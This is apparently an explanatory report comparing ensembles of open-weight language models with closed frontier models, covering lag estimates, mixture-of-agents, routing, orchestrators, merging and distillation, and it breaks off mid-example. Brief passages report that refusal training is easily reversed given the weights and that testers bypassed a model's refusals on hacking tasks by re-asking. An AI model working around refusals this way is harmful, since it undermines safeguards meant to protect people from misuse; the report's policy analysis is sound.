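# Can ensembles of open-weight language models match closed frontier models, and what does that mean for release policy?

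## What are open-weight and closed frontier models, and how far apart are they?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and others can use it only through a service such as a website or a programming interface. Closed frontier models are the most capable closed models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

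An ensemble combines the outputs of two or more models, or of repeated runs of one model, into one result, which is often better than any member's output alone. Ensembles matter for release decisions because developers and governments mostly test one model at a time, and a group of downloadable models might have an ability that none of them has alone. To match closed frontier models, such a group would have to close the gap between them and single open-weight models.

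### Weights, and what happens when a developer publishes them

A language model turns text into numbers, then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also known as parameters. The developer sets them during training by repeatedly making small adjustments to improve the predictions, and afterwards they stay fixed. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files, a program to run them and enough hardware can run the complete model.

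How close a model can come to the top score depends on the hardware available to run it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in September 2026 the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top on a general capability index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Releasing a model's weights is also not enough to make it open source. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

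Downloading a model still has benefits that using it as a service does not. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host the model privately, without sending data back to the developer, and adapt it to their own tasks. They pay only for computing, and the developer cannot alter or discontinue the version they build on. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights.

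The same freedom makes a release permanent. Once the files are public, people can copy and share them and run them unmonitored on private machines. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the old one from other people's disks. Copies keep the safeguards trained into the weights, but these are weak. AISI points out that refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Sometimes reversing it is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

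Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor use, run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests), ban users, repair a safeguard after someone finds a flaw in it, and withdraw the model. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026), a safety filter stopped 28 of the 168 runs by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model from Anthropic. The open-weight models in the same study ran on the researchers' own processors, so no provider could interrupt them.

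Moonshot's newest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from closed to open-weight in under two weeks. When Willison tried it for *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) on 23 October, Moonshot offered it only through its own service and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The company could have changed its mind before then, but it kept the promise, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Developers have to take precautions before a release of this kind. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights.

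### Ensembles and mixtures of experts

Many large open-weight models use a design called "mixture of experts", which sounds like an ensemble but is a feature of a single model. A language model is a stack of similar layers (61 in DeepSeek V3), each containing a feed-forward block that typically holds a large part of the weights. Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that designers replace this block with many such blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token, or word fragment. In DeepSeek V4-Pro, 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters (3.1%) are active for each token, according to Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. This makes a very large model cheaper to run.

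An expert in a mixture-of-experts model cannot answer a question by itself. The developer trains all the experts together, they depend on the rest of the network, and the router chooses among them for every token. The members of an ensemble are complete models. Each reads the task and produces its own complete output, and the ensemble then combines these outputs, which may be text or other finished work. Members can come from rival companies, and each can itself be a mixture-of-experts model. An ensemble made only of repeated runs of a single model is a self-ensemble. Composition is the wider term for every way of making existing models work together, including sending each task to the model that handles it best. Building a composition need not involve training, and for open-weight models a few downloads and a script can be enough.

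### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual measure of the distance is lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Computing lag over several years takes a scale that outlives individual benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, because models reach the top of most of them within a few years or even months. One solution comes from educational testing and has the name item response theory. In its common form, the chance that a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b is

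1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a expresses how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A statistician fits all the abilities and difficulties at once to a large table of results. Two models then land on the same scale even if they never took the same test, so long as other models connect them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out such a method for stitching benchmarks together, the idea behind the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes its Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* as an item response theory estimate too. Points on scales like these have no natural unit, so lag in days or months is easier to interpret than a difference in score.

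The most recent general estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, it counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

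Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The other 29 days have passed since then, because lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot was already selling access to the finished model for 12 of the first 64 days. Raschka finds that earlier flagships trailed by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) when they were released, with no steady trend.

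Epoch AI measured the lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That average depends on a lenient test, in which Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month average is more comparable to Raschka's figures, which use plain scores, but only loosely, because Epoch averaged over five months and Raschka used a single day.

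Mozilla, which champions open models, estimated the gap using time-horizon data from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. At a given moment, closed models could therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction.

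Other measurements find a longer gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in April 2026. AISI measured hacking skills in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two newer results, one on hacking and one on visual reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

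| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Fitted trend | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
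| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best on each day | General | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more to public benchmarks than closed developers do. If so, estimates based on public benchmarks somewhat understate the lag.

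The gap also depends on the length of the tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, equalled Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short security tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

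It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's newer figure for hacking is smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's general average rose from three months to four. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer an explanation that fits both trends. A closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. They divide the history of language models into three such eras and find that the time open-weight models took to catch up with the era's first closed model roughly halved from each era to the next. This catch-up time differs from the lag behind the current leader, which has usually advanced by then.

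All of these figures are based on public release dates, but the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in question earlier, in private. Open-weight models therefore lag the laboratories' best internal models by longer than the table shows, though outsiders cannot measure how much longer.

### How the distance varies with the task

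An average over many benchmarks hides how widely the gap between open-weight and closed models varies. At one end of the range is CTI-REALM, a benchmark of defensive security work. An agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools) reads a report about a hacking campaign, works out which logs would have recorded the intrusion, queries those logs, and writes a rule that would detect it. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on the same 50 tasks. A model can earn between 0 and 1 on each task, with up to 0.65 for the final detection.

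Two open-weight models had the highest averages, GLM-5.3-flash (0.74) and Kimi K3 (0.72). The best closed models were Grok 4.6 (0.71), Claude Opus 5 (0.69) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.68). These differences are too small to rank the models, because a separate complete run of GLM-5.3-flash averaged 0.70, which would have put it third. But running all 50 tasks cost $2 with GLM-5.3-flash and $50 with Claude Opus 5.

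Garg and colleagues also found that a test setting can make models appear to differ in ability. The benchmark's published rules allow an agent 70 messages per task, and an agent that runs out scores zero, even if it had already passed some stages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks. With a higher limit, its reward rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The leading open-weight and closed models were level under either limit, so the main finding does not depend on it.

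The result depends on the choice of closed models. The seven that Garg and colleagues tested include none from the Claude Fable series, although Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were both out by early September. They found parity with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on one kind of work, and a stronger closed model might have scored higher.

OpenWSP, the benchmark that Moreira and Lumburovska published on 30 November 2026, is at the other end. It tests weight-space programming, in which an agent directly reads and rewrites the weights of another, much smaller model without the usual training methods. In one task, the agent has to identify which of two nearly identical models hides a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour. In another, it has to make a model better at writing database queries by editing its weights. Scores run from 0 (no better than the baseline) to 100 (perfect). OpenAI's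 GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5.

The open-weight models in that comparison were small, however. Moreira and Lumburovska tested Qwen3.8-27B, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling 2 Mini, each of which they could run on one to four processors. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and the comparison included none of the largest open-weight models. The smallest closed models did about as badly as the open ones, with scores of 8.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6.8 for GPT-6 Luna. Much of the gap between open and closed models may therefore be due to model size.

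Size cannot be the whole explanation for the gap, because Qwen3.8-27B matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.68 on CTI-REALM but had only about a seventh of the leader's score on OpenWSP. Language models are used to writing detection rules and log queries, but hardly anyone had asked them to rewrite weights before late 2026. The open-weight models failed on OpenWSP despite trying. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the small model it was given to edit in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits scored zero. Despite its low prices, Qwen3.8-27B cost more per run than GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.83 against $0.61, because it wrote about ten times as much text.

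Between these extremes, Mozilla sorts ordinary uses into three groups, mostly from tests that the developers ran themselves. Kimi K3 led a test of building website interfaces when it first appeared, came within half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal, and clearly trailed Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. It did worse still on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models, though it was only about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. An ensemble of open-weight models therefore has a different gap to close on each task, and its result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

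### The share of the gap closed

To compare ensembles across tasks with different scales, one can express the improvement as a share of the distance:

share of the gap closed = (ensemble score − best single open model's score) / (closed model's score − best single open model's score).

Suppose the best single open-weight model scores 60 on a benchmark, the closed model scores 80 and the ensemble scores 70. The ensemble has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the two models, so the share is 50%. A share of 100% means the ensemble matches the closed model, and a negative share means it does worse than the best open-weight model alone.

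The share depends heavily on both baselines. If the same ensemble, still at 70, is compared with an older closed model that scores 72, the share becomes 10/12, or 83%. Against a newer one at 90, it is 10/30, or 33%. The leading closed model changes every few months, so a share has no fixed meaning without the closed model's name and version. Choosing a weak open baseline also inflates the share. If someone measures from a member that scores 50 instead of the best open-weight model at 60, the share against the closed model at 80 rises from 50% to 67% with no improvement in the ensemble. The best open-weight model may also lie outside the ensemble. If it scores 72, the share against the closed model at 80 is −2/8, or −25%, and it makes more sense to use that open-weight model alone.

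The measure is unreliable when the gap is very small. If the open-weight model scores 60 and the closed one 61, a chance variation of one point moves the share by 100 percentage points. On CTI-REALM, the best open-weight score was slightly above the best closed one, so the denominator is negative and the share has no useful meaning. Any report of the share therefore has to include the raw scores. It also has to list every model in the ensemble, because an ensemble that includes a closed model doesn't show what open-weight models can do alone.

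Some authors use similar terms for a different quantity. Moreira and Lumburovska score many of their tasks by how much of the gap an agent closes between an unedited small model and a perfect score, so 100% means a perfect score. For ensembles, 100% means matching a particular closed model, almost always a released one because outsiders cannot test the others. An ensemble that closes the whole gap to the best model on sale may still be well short of a model that a laboratory has withheld.

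## How are the answers of several models combined?

Most methods for combining language models use only the text the models write, so they work with both open-weight and closed models. A few methods average the models' probabilities or merge their weights. These methods need access that the developers of closed models rarely give, so they are mainly an option for open-weight models.

### Mixture of agents, step by step

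The best-known text-based method is the mixture of agents, an ensemble in layers in which each model reads the previous layer's answers before writing its own. It comes from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The standard version has three layers and a panel of six models:

1. Each of the six models receives the user's question and answers it alone.
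2. The same six models answer again. This time the prompt contains an instruction, the six answers from step 1 as a numbered list, and the question.
3. One model, the aggregator, receives the same instruction and question with the six answers from step 2. The user sees only the aggregator's answer.

The model receives an instruction to write a single high-quality answer that draws on all the others without simply copying them. The instruction includes a warning that some of them may be biased or wrong.

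In the paper's notation, x₁ is the question, xᵢ is the prompt for layer i, and Aᵢⱼ is the j-th of the n models in that layer. Each layer's answers go into the next layer's prompt:

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ₌₁ⁿ [Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ.

Here ⊕ means inserting the n answers into the instruction, and + means joining two pieces of text. The last layer has only one model, so the final answer of a three-layer ensemble is A₃₁(x₃). The standard version therefore makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 model calls per question. A cheaper version, MoA-Lite, has two layers and makes 6 + 1 = 7.

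The method's main practical drawback is delay. The models in a layer can run at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the slowest model in the previous one, and the user sees no text until the last layer starts producing its answer.

One of the paper's examples shows what two layers do. A user wrote, "I want to talk about 'Smooth', a song by Rob Thomas," and six models replied. Llama 3 70B explained that the song was a collaboration between Matchbox Twenty singer Rob Thomas and guitarist Santana. Qwen1.5-110B described its blend of rock, pop and Latin music, and WizardLM-2 8x22B mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the US Billboard chart. A grader based on GPT-4 gave WizardLM's reply a preference score of 0.99 out of 1, Qwen1.5-110B's reply 0.35, and the other four replies 0.

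The second prompt, x₂, consisted of the instruction, these six replies and the user's message. Qwen1.5-110B, now acting as the aggregator, wrote a reply that included all three points. This reply scored 0.99, as high as the best reply on the panel and far higher than the aggregator's first attempt. An aggregator can also score higher than every reply on the panel. When a user asked how to become an author, no panel reply scored above 0.16, but the combined reply scored 0.33.

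### What the 2024 experiments found

Wang and colleagues built their standard ensemble entirely from open-weight models, all now long outdated. The panel consisted of Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, WizardLM 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX, with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. The ensemble scored 65.1% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o), a leading closed model at the time. The best panel member, WizardLM, scored 51.3%. The ensemble thus closed 223% of the gap between WizardLM and GPT-4o, (65.1 − 51.3) / (57.5 − 51.3).

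AlpacaEval 2.0 tests a model on 805 instructions that resemble everyday requests. For each one, a grader based on GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4 and estimates how likely the model's answer is to be preferred. A statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The resulting rankings follow human preferences closely, but people can prefer a wrong answer.

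Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added other benchmarks when they published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the ensemble did less well on all of them than on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from users, it scored 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4o and 71.3% for WizardLM alone, so it closed 77% of the gap between those two models. MoA-Lite, which makes seven calls, also scored 71.3%, no better than a single call to WizardLM. On four benchmarks with checkable answers, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, MoA-Lite beat the best panel member by between one and three percentage points.

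Wang and colleagues also changed one part of the ensemble at a time. They tested these changes on AlpacaEval, mostly with two layers and with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. The score was 47.8% with one panel model, 58.8% with two, 58.0% with three and 61.3% with all six. Adding a third layer raised it to 65.1%, but the average cost of a question rose from about 0.9 cents to 3.2 cents. On a mathematics benchmark, the second layer raised Qwen1.5-110B's score from 50.0% to 57.0%, and the third added only 0.6 points.

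Qwen1.5-110B scored clearly lower when it had to choose one of the six answers instead of writing a new one, which suggests that the aggregator does more than pick the best answer. The aggregator's text overlapped somewhat more with the answers that the grader preferred, so it seems to borrow selectively from the panel.

The choice of aggregator made a large difference. With the same six panel models, the score ranged from 41.5% when DBRX wrote the final answer to 61.3% when Qwen1.5-110B did. WizardLM, the strongest member on its own, reached only 52.9% as aggregator. Using GPT-4o for the last step of the three-layer ensemble raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.4% to 90.3%, although the other twelve calls still went to open-weight models.

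The experiments on diversity are harder to interpret. Combining six answers from Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%, while combining one answer from each of six models scored 61.3%, and Wang and colleagues concluded that using different models helps. But six answers from WizardLM, combined by the same aggregator, scored higher still, at 63.8%. A later method, Self-MoA, builds on repeated sampling from one strong model.

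### Voting, ranking and routing

Voting is simpler than writing a new answer. Each model responds, and the most common response is chosen. This takes no extra model, but a program has to tell when two responses are the same. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Two essays or two computer programs are almost never identical, so a plain vote cannot combine them. Voting also discards a correct answer when a wrong one is more common.

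A vote can combine repeated runs of one model. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) tried this with each of three closed models in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With five votes, GPT-5 improved from 89.8% to 91.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained less than half a percentage point.

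Debate methods let the models read and criticise one another's answers before settling on one. Wang and colleagues adapted two such methods to open-ended requests and compared them with a two-layer mixture of agents on AlpacaEval. The debate methods scored 53.5% and 47.6%, and the mixture of agents scored 61.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the debate methods, because they were designed for questions with short, definite answers.

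Ranking works for essays and code as well as for short answers. A model or a program scores each answer from the panel, and the ensemble returns the one with the highest score. The ensemble's accuracy cannot exceed the pooled score, which is the share of items that at least one model gets right. How close it comes depends on the scorer. For code, running a set of tests may be enough to identify the wrong answers. For most other questions, the scorer is another language model, which may not recognise the right answer.

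Smoothie is a method that picks among models' answers without using any known correct ones. Nielsen and colleagues tested it on a pool of closed and open-weight models. When it was restricted to one model for all questions, its scores were identical to those of the open-weight Qwen3-32B, so it had evidently chosen that model, even though all three closed models in the pool had higher average scores.

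A router chooses a model before any model has answered. It sends each task to the model it predicts will do best, so it usually needs only one call to a large model. To predict well, it needs data on how each model performs on similar tasks. It fails when the wording of a question reveals little about which model will succeed. RouterDC, a router that Nielsen and colleagues trained on 500 questions, did worse on average than Qwen3-32B alone, although it could have sent every question to a better model. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that RouterDC scored 28% on one reasoning benchmark, while choosing a model at random gave 32%.

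Routers can also decide whether a request needs an ensemble. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* describes a router published in 2026 that sends simple requests to one fast model and difficult ones to a panel. This avoids running several models when one is enough.

### A judge before the aggregator

In a mixture of agents, the aggregator has to compare the answers and write a new one in the same step. Some newer systems have a judge that compares them first. OpenRouter's *Fusion*, a commercial service, sends a request to several models in parallel and lets each search the web. The judge then lists where the answers agree or contradict one another, which points they cover only partly, which insights appear in only one answer, and what they all missed. The model acting as judge also writes the final answer from this analysis. OpenRouter charges the user for every call.

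vLLM's version makes separate calls for the analysis and the final answer, so a panel of three needs five calls. If a panel model fails, the operator can choose to continue with the others or to stop. An ensemble can also work as an agent, but only the model making the final call can use tools. The panel models see the results of earlier tool use and give their views as text. This prevents them from taking conflicting actions, but the calls add up, because the whole panel meets again after each tool result. With three panel models, a task of 40 such steps would take 200 calls.

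A written comparison makes it easier for the aggregator to notice disagreements and for a person to check how the ensemble reached its answer. But it doesn't supply missing knowledge, so a judge can detect an error shared by the whole panel only if it knows something the panel doesn't. The choice of judge therefore matters as much as the choice of panel. In vLLM's example configuration, two panel members are open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the third member and the judge are both Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who wants a fully open ensemble can replace Gemini in both roles with open-weight models and run every model on private machines.

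### Trained orchestrators

The methods so far follow a fixed plan, whereas an orchestrator decides for each task which models to use, in which order and for what. The Japanese company Sakana AI presented two orchestrators, Trinity and the Conductor, at ICLR 2026. Both used the same pool of three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and three open-weight ones (Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen3-32B, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning).

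Trinity uses a very small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose which model acts next and in what role. At each turn, the small model reads the question and everything the other models have written so far. Trinity uses the small model's internal state, a list of about a thousand numbers, and ignores the text it would write next. A single extra layer turns these numbers into scores for the seven pool entries and three roles. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker produces a solution, and a verifier accepts the solution or sends it back. Work stops when a verifier accepts a solution or after a set number of turns, normally five.

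Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm creates about 32 slightly different versions of the orchestrator, runs each 16 times, and blends them into the next version, giving more weight to those that answered more questions correctly. Trinity averaged 70.4% on four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and programming. The average fell to 67.0% without the roles and to 66.0% with GPT-5 in every role, so choosing the role and choosing the model both contributed.

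On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Trinity scored a record 86.2% when Xu and colleagues let the models write at full length, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone. But by the end of training, Trinity was using only the three closed models on that benchmark, so the record reflects the performance of closed models, even though the pool also included open-weight ones.

The Conductor, a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, writes its plans in words. Each plan contains three lists: which models to call, what to tell each one, and which earlier answers each may read. For one programming problem, it assigned one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another to implement it after reading the first one's work. Plans have three steps on average and at most five. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems. It received a reward of 1 for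 a right final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 if a program could not read the plan.

They then compared it with other methods on the same pool and the same four types of benchmark. To limit costs, they capped each model's output at 4,096 tokens and kept reasoning to a minimum.

| Method | How it combines the pool | Average score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | Writes a plan with subtasks | 72.4% | 2.4 cents |
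| Mixture of agents | Seven answers and an aggregator | 62.1% | 4.9 cents |
| MasRouter | Picks models and a ready-made workflow | 56.9% | 1.3 cents |
| Smoothie | Picks one of the seven answers | 56.5% | 3.9 cents |
| RouterDC | Picks one model in advance | 52.4% | 0.6 cents |

The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 64.1%, so only the Conductor improved on it. The mixture of agents did especially badly on LiveCodeBench, scoring 38.6% against 57.5% for GPT-5 alone. The logs contained many cases where wrong programs from weaker models had misled the aggregator. However, Nielsen and colleagues chose the aggregator at random, and aggregators had already differed greatly in the 2024 experiments. The mixture would probably have done better with a well-chosen aggregator.

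The Conductor's training was also important. GPT-5, planning without special training, scored 50.9% on LiveCodeBench with the full pool and 67.4% with only the closed models, well below the 82.9% it scores when answering directly. It gave weak models unsuitable jobs, such as the final check of a solution. The trained Conductor scored 83.9% in this comparison, which had no tight output limits.

In one test, Nielsen and colleagues used an ensemble in which every model, including the orchestrator, was open-weight. They trained the Conductor further on random subsets of the pool and then let it use only the open-weight models. Under the output limits, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was a fairly easy target, though, because it had no reasoning budget and the lowest average of the three closed models under these limits.

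### Averaging probabilities

Someone who can see inside the models can combine them before they have written anything. The ensemble averages the probabilities that its members give to each possible next token. If one model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.35 and 0.65. For n models, the averaged probability of a token t is

p(t) = (p₁(t) + … + pₙ(t)) / n.

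The ensemble uses these averages to choose a token and adds it to the text, and all the models continue from there. One model can therefore correct another mid-sentence, before a wrong word affects the rest of the answer.

The main difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. One model may have a single token for "unbelievable" where another uses three, so their probabilities refer to different pieces of text. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes two ways to align the probabilities. GaC maps every model's tokens to a combined vocabulary, and DeePEn translates the probabilities into a shared mathematical space and back. Other methods match each token to the one with the most similar spelling in another model's vocabulary, according to the *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025).

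All such matching makes mistakes. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) reports that models tend to disagree sharply about wrongly matched tokens, and gives those tokens less weight. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) avoids matching by converting all predictions to bytes, the small units in which computers store text.

Long answers are also a problem, because a badly matched token can disturb everything after it and every model has to run for each token. *When to Ensemble* therefore proposes combining the models only at selected points in the text. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) reduces the computation by picking one model at random for each token and drawing from that model's probabilities alone, which is equivalent to drawing from the averaged probabilities of all the models.

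### Merging weights

Merging combines the models themselves into one, which then costs no more to run than any of the originals. The simplest method is to average each weight across the models. Another, task arithmetic, starts from a base model with weights θ₀ from which others have trained specialised versions, or experts. It measures how far training moved each expert, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and adds up the changes:

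θ* = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₘ),

where m is the number of experts and λ sets the strength of the changes. More elaborate methods try to keep the changes from interfering with one another. TIES, for example, removes small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, while DARE drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest.

Merging models by summing their weights requires them to have the same architecture. It works best when they were also trained from the same base model, because corresponding weights then have similar functions. Merging therefore cannot combine Kimi K3 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which differ in size and design, but it suits models that different people have trained from one open-weight base.

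Even within a family, a merged model can lose a skill almost entirely. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained five experts from each of three small base models. The experts specialised in mathematics, code, science, following instructions and using tools. They then merged the experts and divided the merged model's score on each of eight benchmarks by the relevant expert's score.

With Qwen3-8B as the base, a method called DELLA retained 99% of the experts' performance on average and beat them on all five benchmarks of mathematics, code and science. But it scored only 37.8% on tool use, against 67.5% for the tool expert. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic retained 91% on average but scored 31.1% on tool use. The experts that had never trained on tools scored nearly 30%, so almost none of the tool expert's skill survived. These losses matter because agents depend on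 tool use. With Llama-3.2-3B, the best method retained only 57% of the experts' performance on average.

Further training preserved the skills more evenly. In this approach, a new model writes its own answers, and the relevant expert gives feedback on every token. The new models kept at least 71% of the expert's score on every benchmark with Qwen3-4B, and at least 86% with Qwen3-8B. Training took about 10 hours for Qwen3-4B and 13 hours for Qwen3-8B, whereas task arithmetic on Qwen3-4B took 37 seconds.

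### Training one model on an ensemble's answers

Distillation, which trains a student model on the output of teacher models, also works when the models are unrelated, because the student can learn from the teachers' text without their weights or vocabularies. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMs* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of agents as the teacher and turns the combination into a single downloadable model.

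The teacher was a two-layer ensemble of open-weight models. WizardLM 8x22B, Qwen2-72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B formed the panel, and Qwen1.5-110B aggregated their answers. The ensemble answered about 66,000 requests, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained to imitate those answers. The smaller model's Arena-Hard score rose from 19.5% to 40.8%.

In a second stage, the student wrote five answers to each of 6,000 requests. Another ensemble of open-weight models compared the answers in pairs to find the best and the worst, and further training made the student more likely to write answers like the best. This brought its Arena-Hard score to 48.3%, while the original teacher scored 75.9%. Gemma 2 9B went through the same process and rose from 42.0% to 55.6%. On AlpacaEval, Gemma reached 63.8%, slightly above the teacher's 62.5%.

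Training on several models' combined answers worked better than training on their separate answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.8% on Arena-Hard after training on combined answers from five models, compared with 26.7% after training on all five separate answers and 26.4% after training on one chosen at random for each request. Training on the best of the five answers, as chosen by a scoring model, came close at 38.6%. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, training on the ensemble's answers also gave better results than training on answers from GPT-4o, a closed model, but this was not true on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns.

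GPT-4 grades the answers in all three benchmarks, and much of the improvement may be in the style and completeness of answers. For mathematics and coding, Wang and colleagues report only that the training did no harm. Their results are therefore weak evidence that distillation can pass on an ensemble's ability to solve harder problems.

A model can even learn from an ensemble in which it is the strongest member. Wang and colleagues combined Gemma 2 9B with two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and also used Gemma as the aggregator. On AlpacaEval, Gemma alone scored 48.5% and the ensemble scored 58.6%. After training on the ensemble's answers, Gemma scored 54.2% with a single call per question, which is more than half of the ensemble's gain.

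## When do models correct one another, and when do they share mistakes?

Combining models helps when they make different mistakes, because the models that get a question right can outvote or correct those that get it wrong. When they all make the same mistake, voting selects that mistake, and an aggregator receives several answers that support it. The gain from an ensemble therefore depends on both how good each model is and how much the models' errors overlap.

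### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that three models answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and one model's success on a question does not change the odds for the others. The majority is right if all three models are right or if exactly two are:

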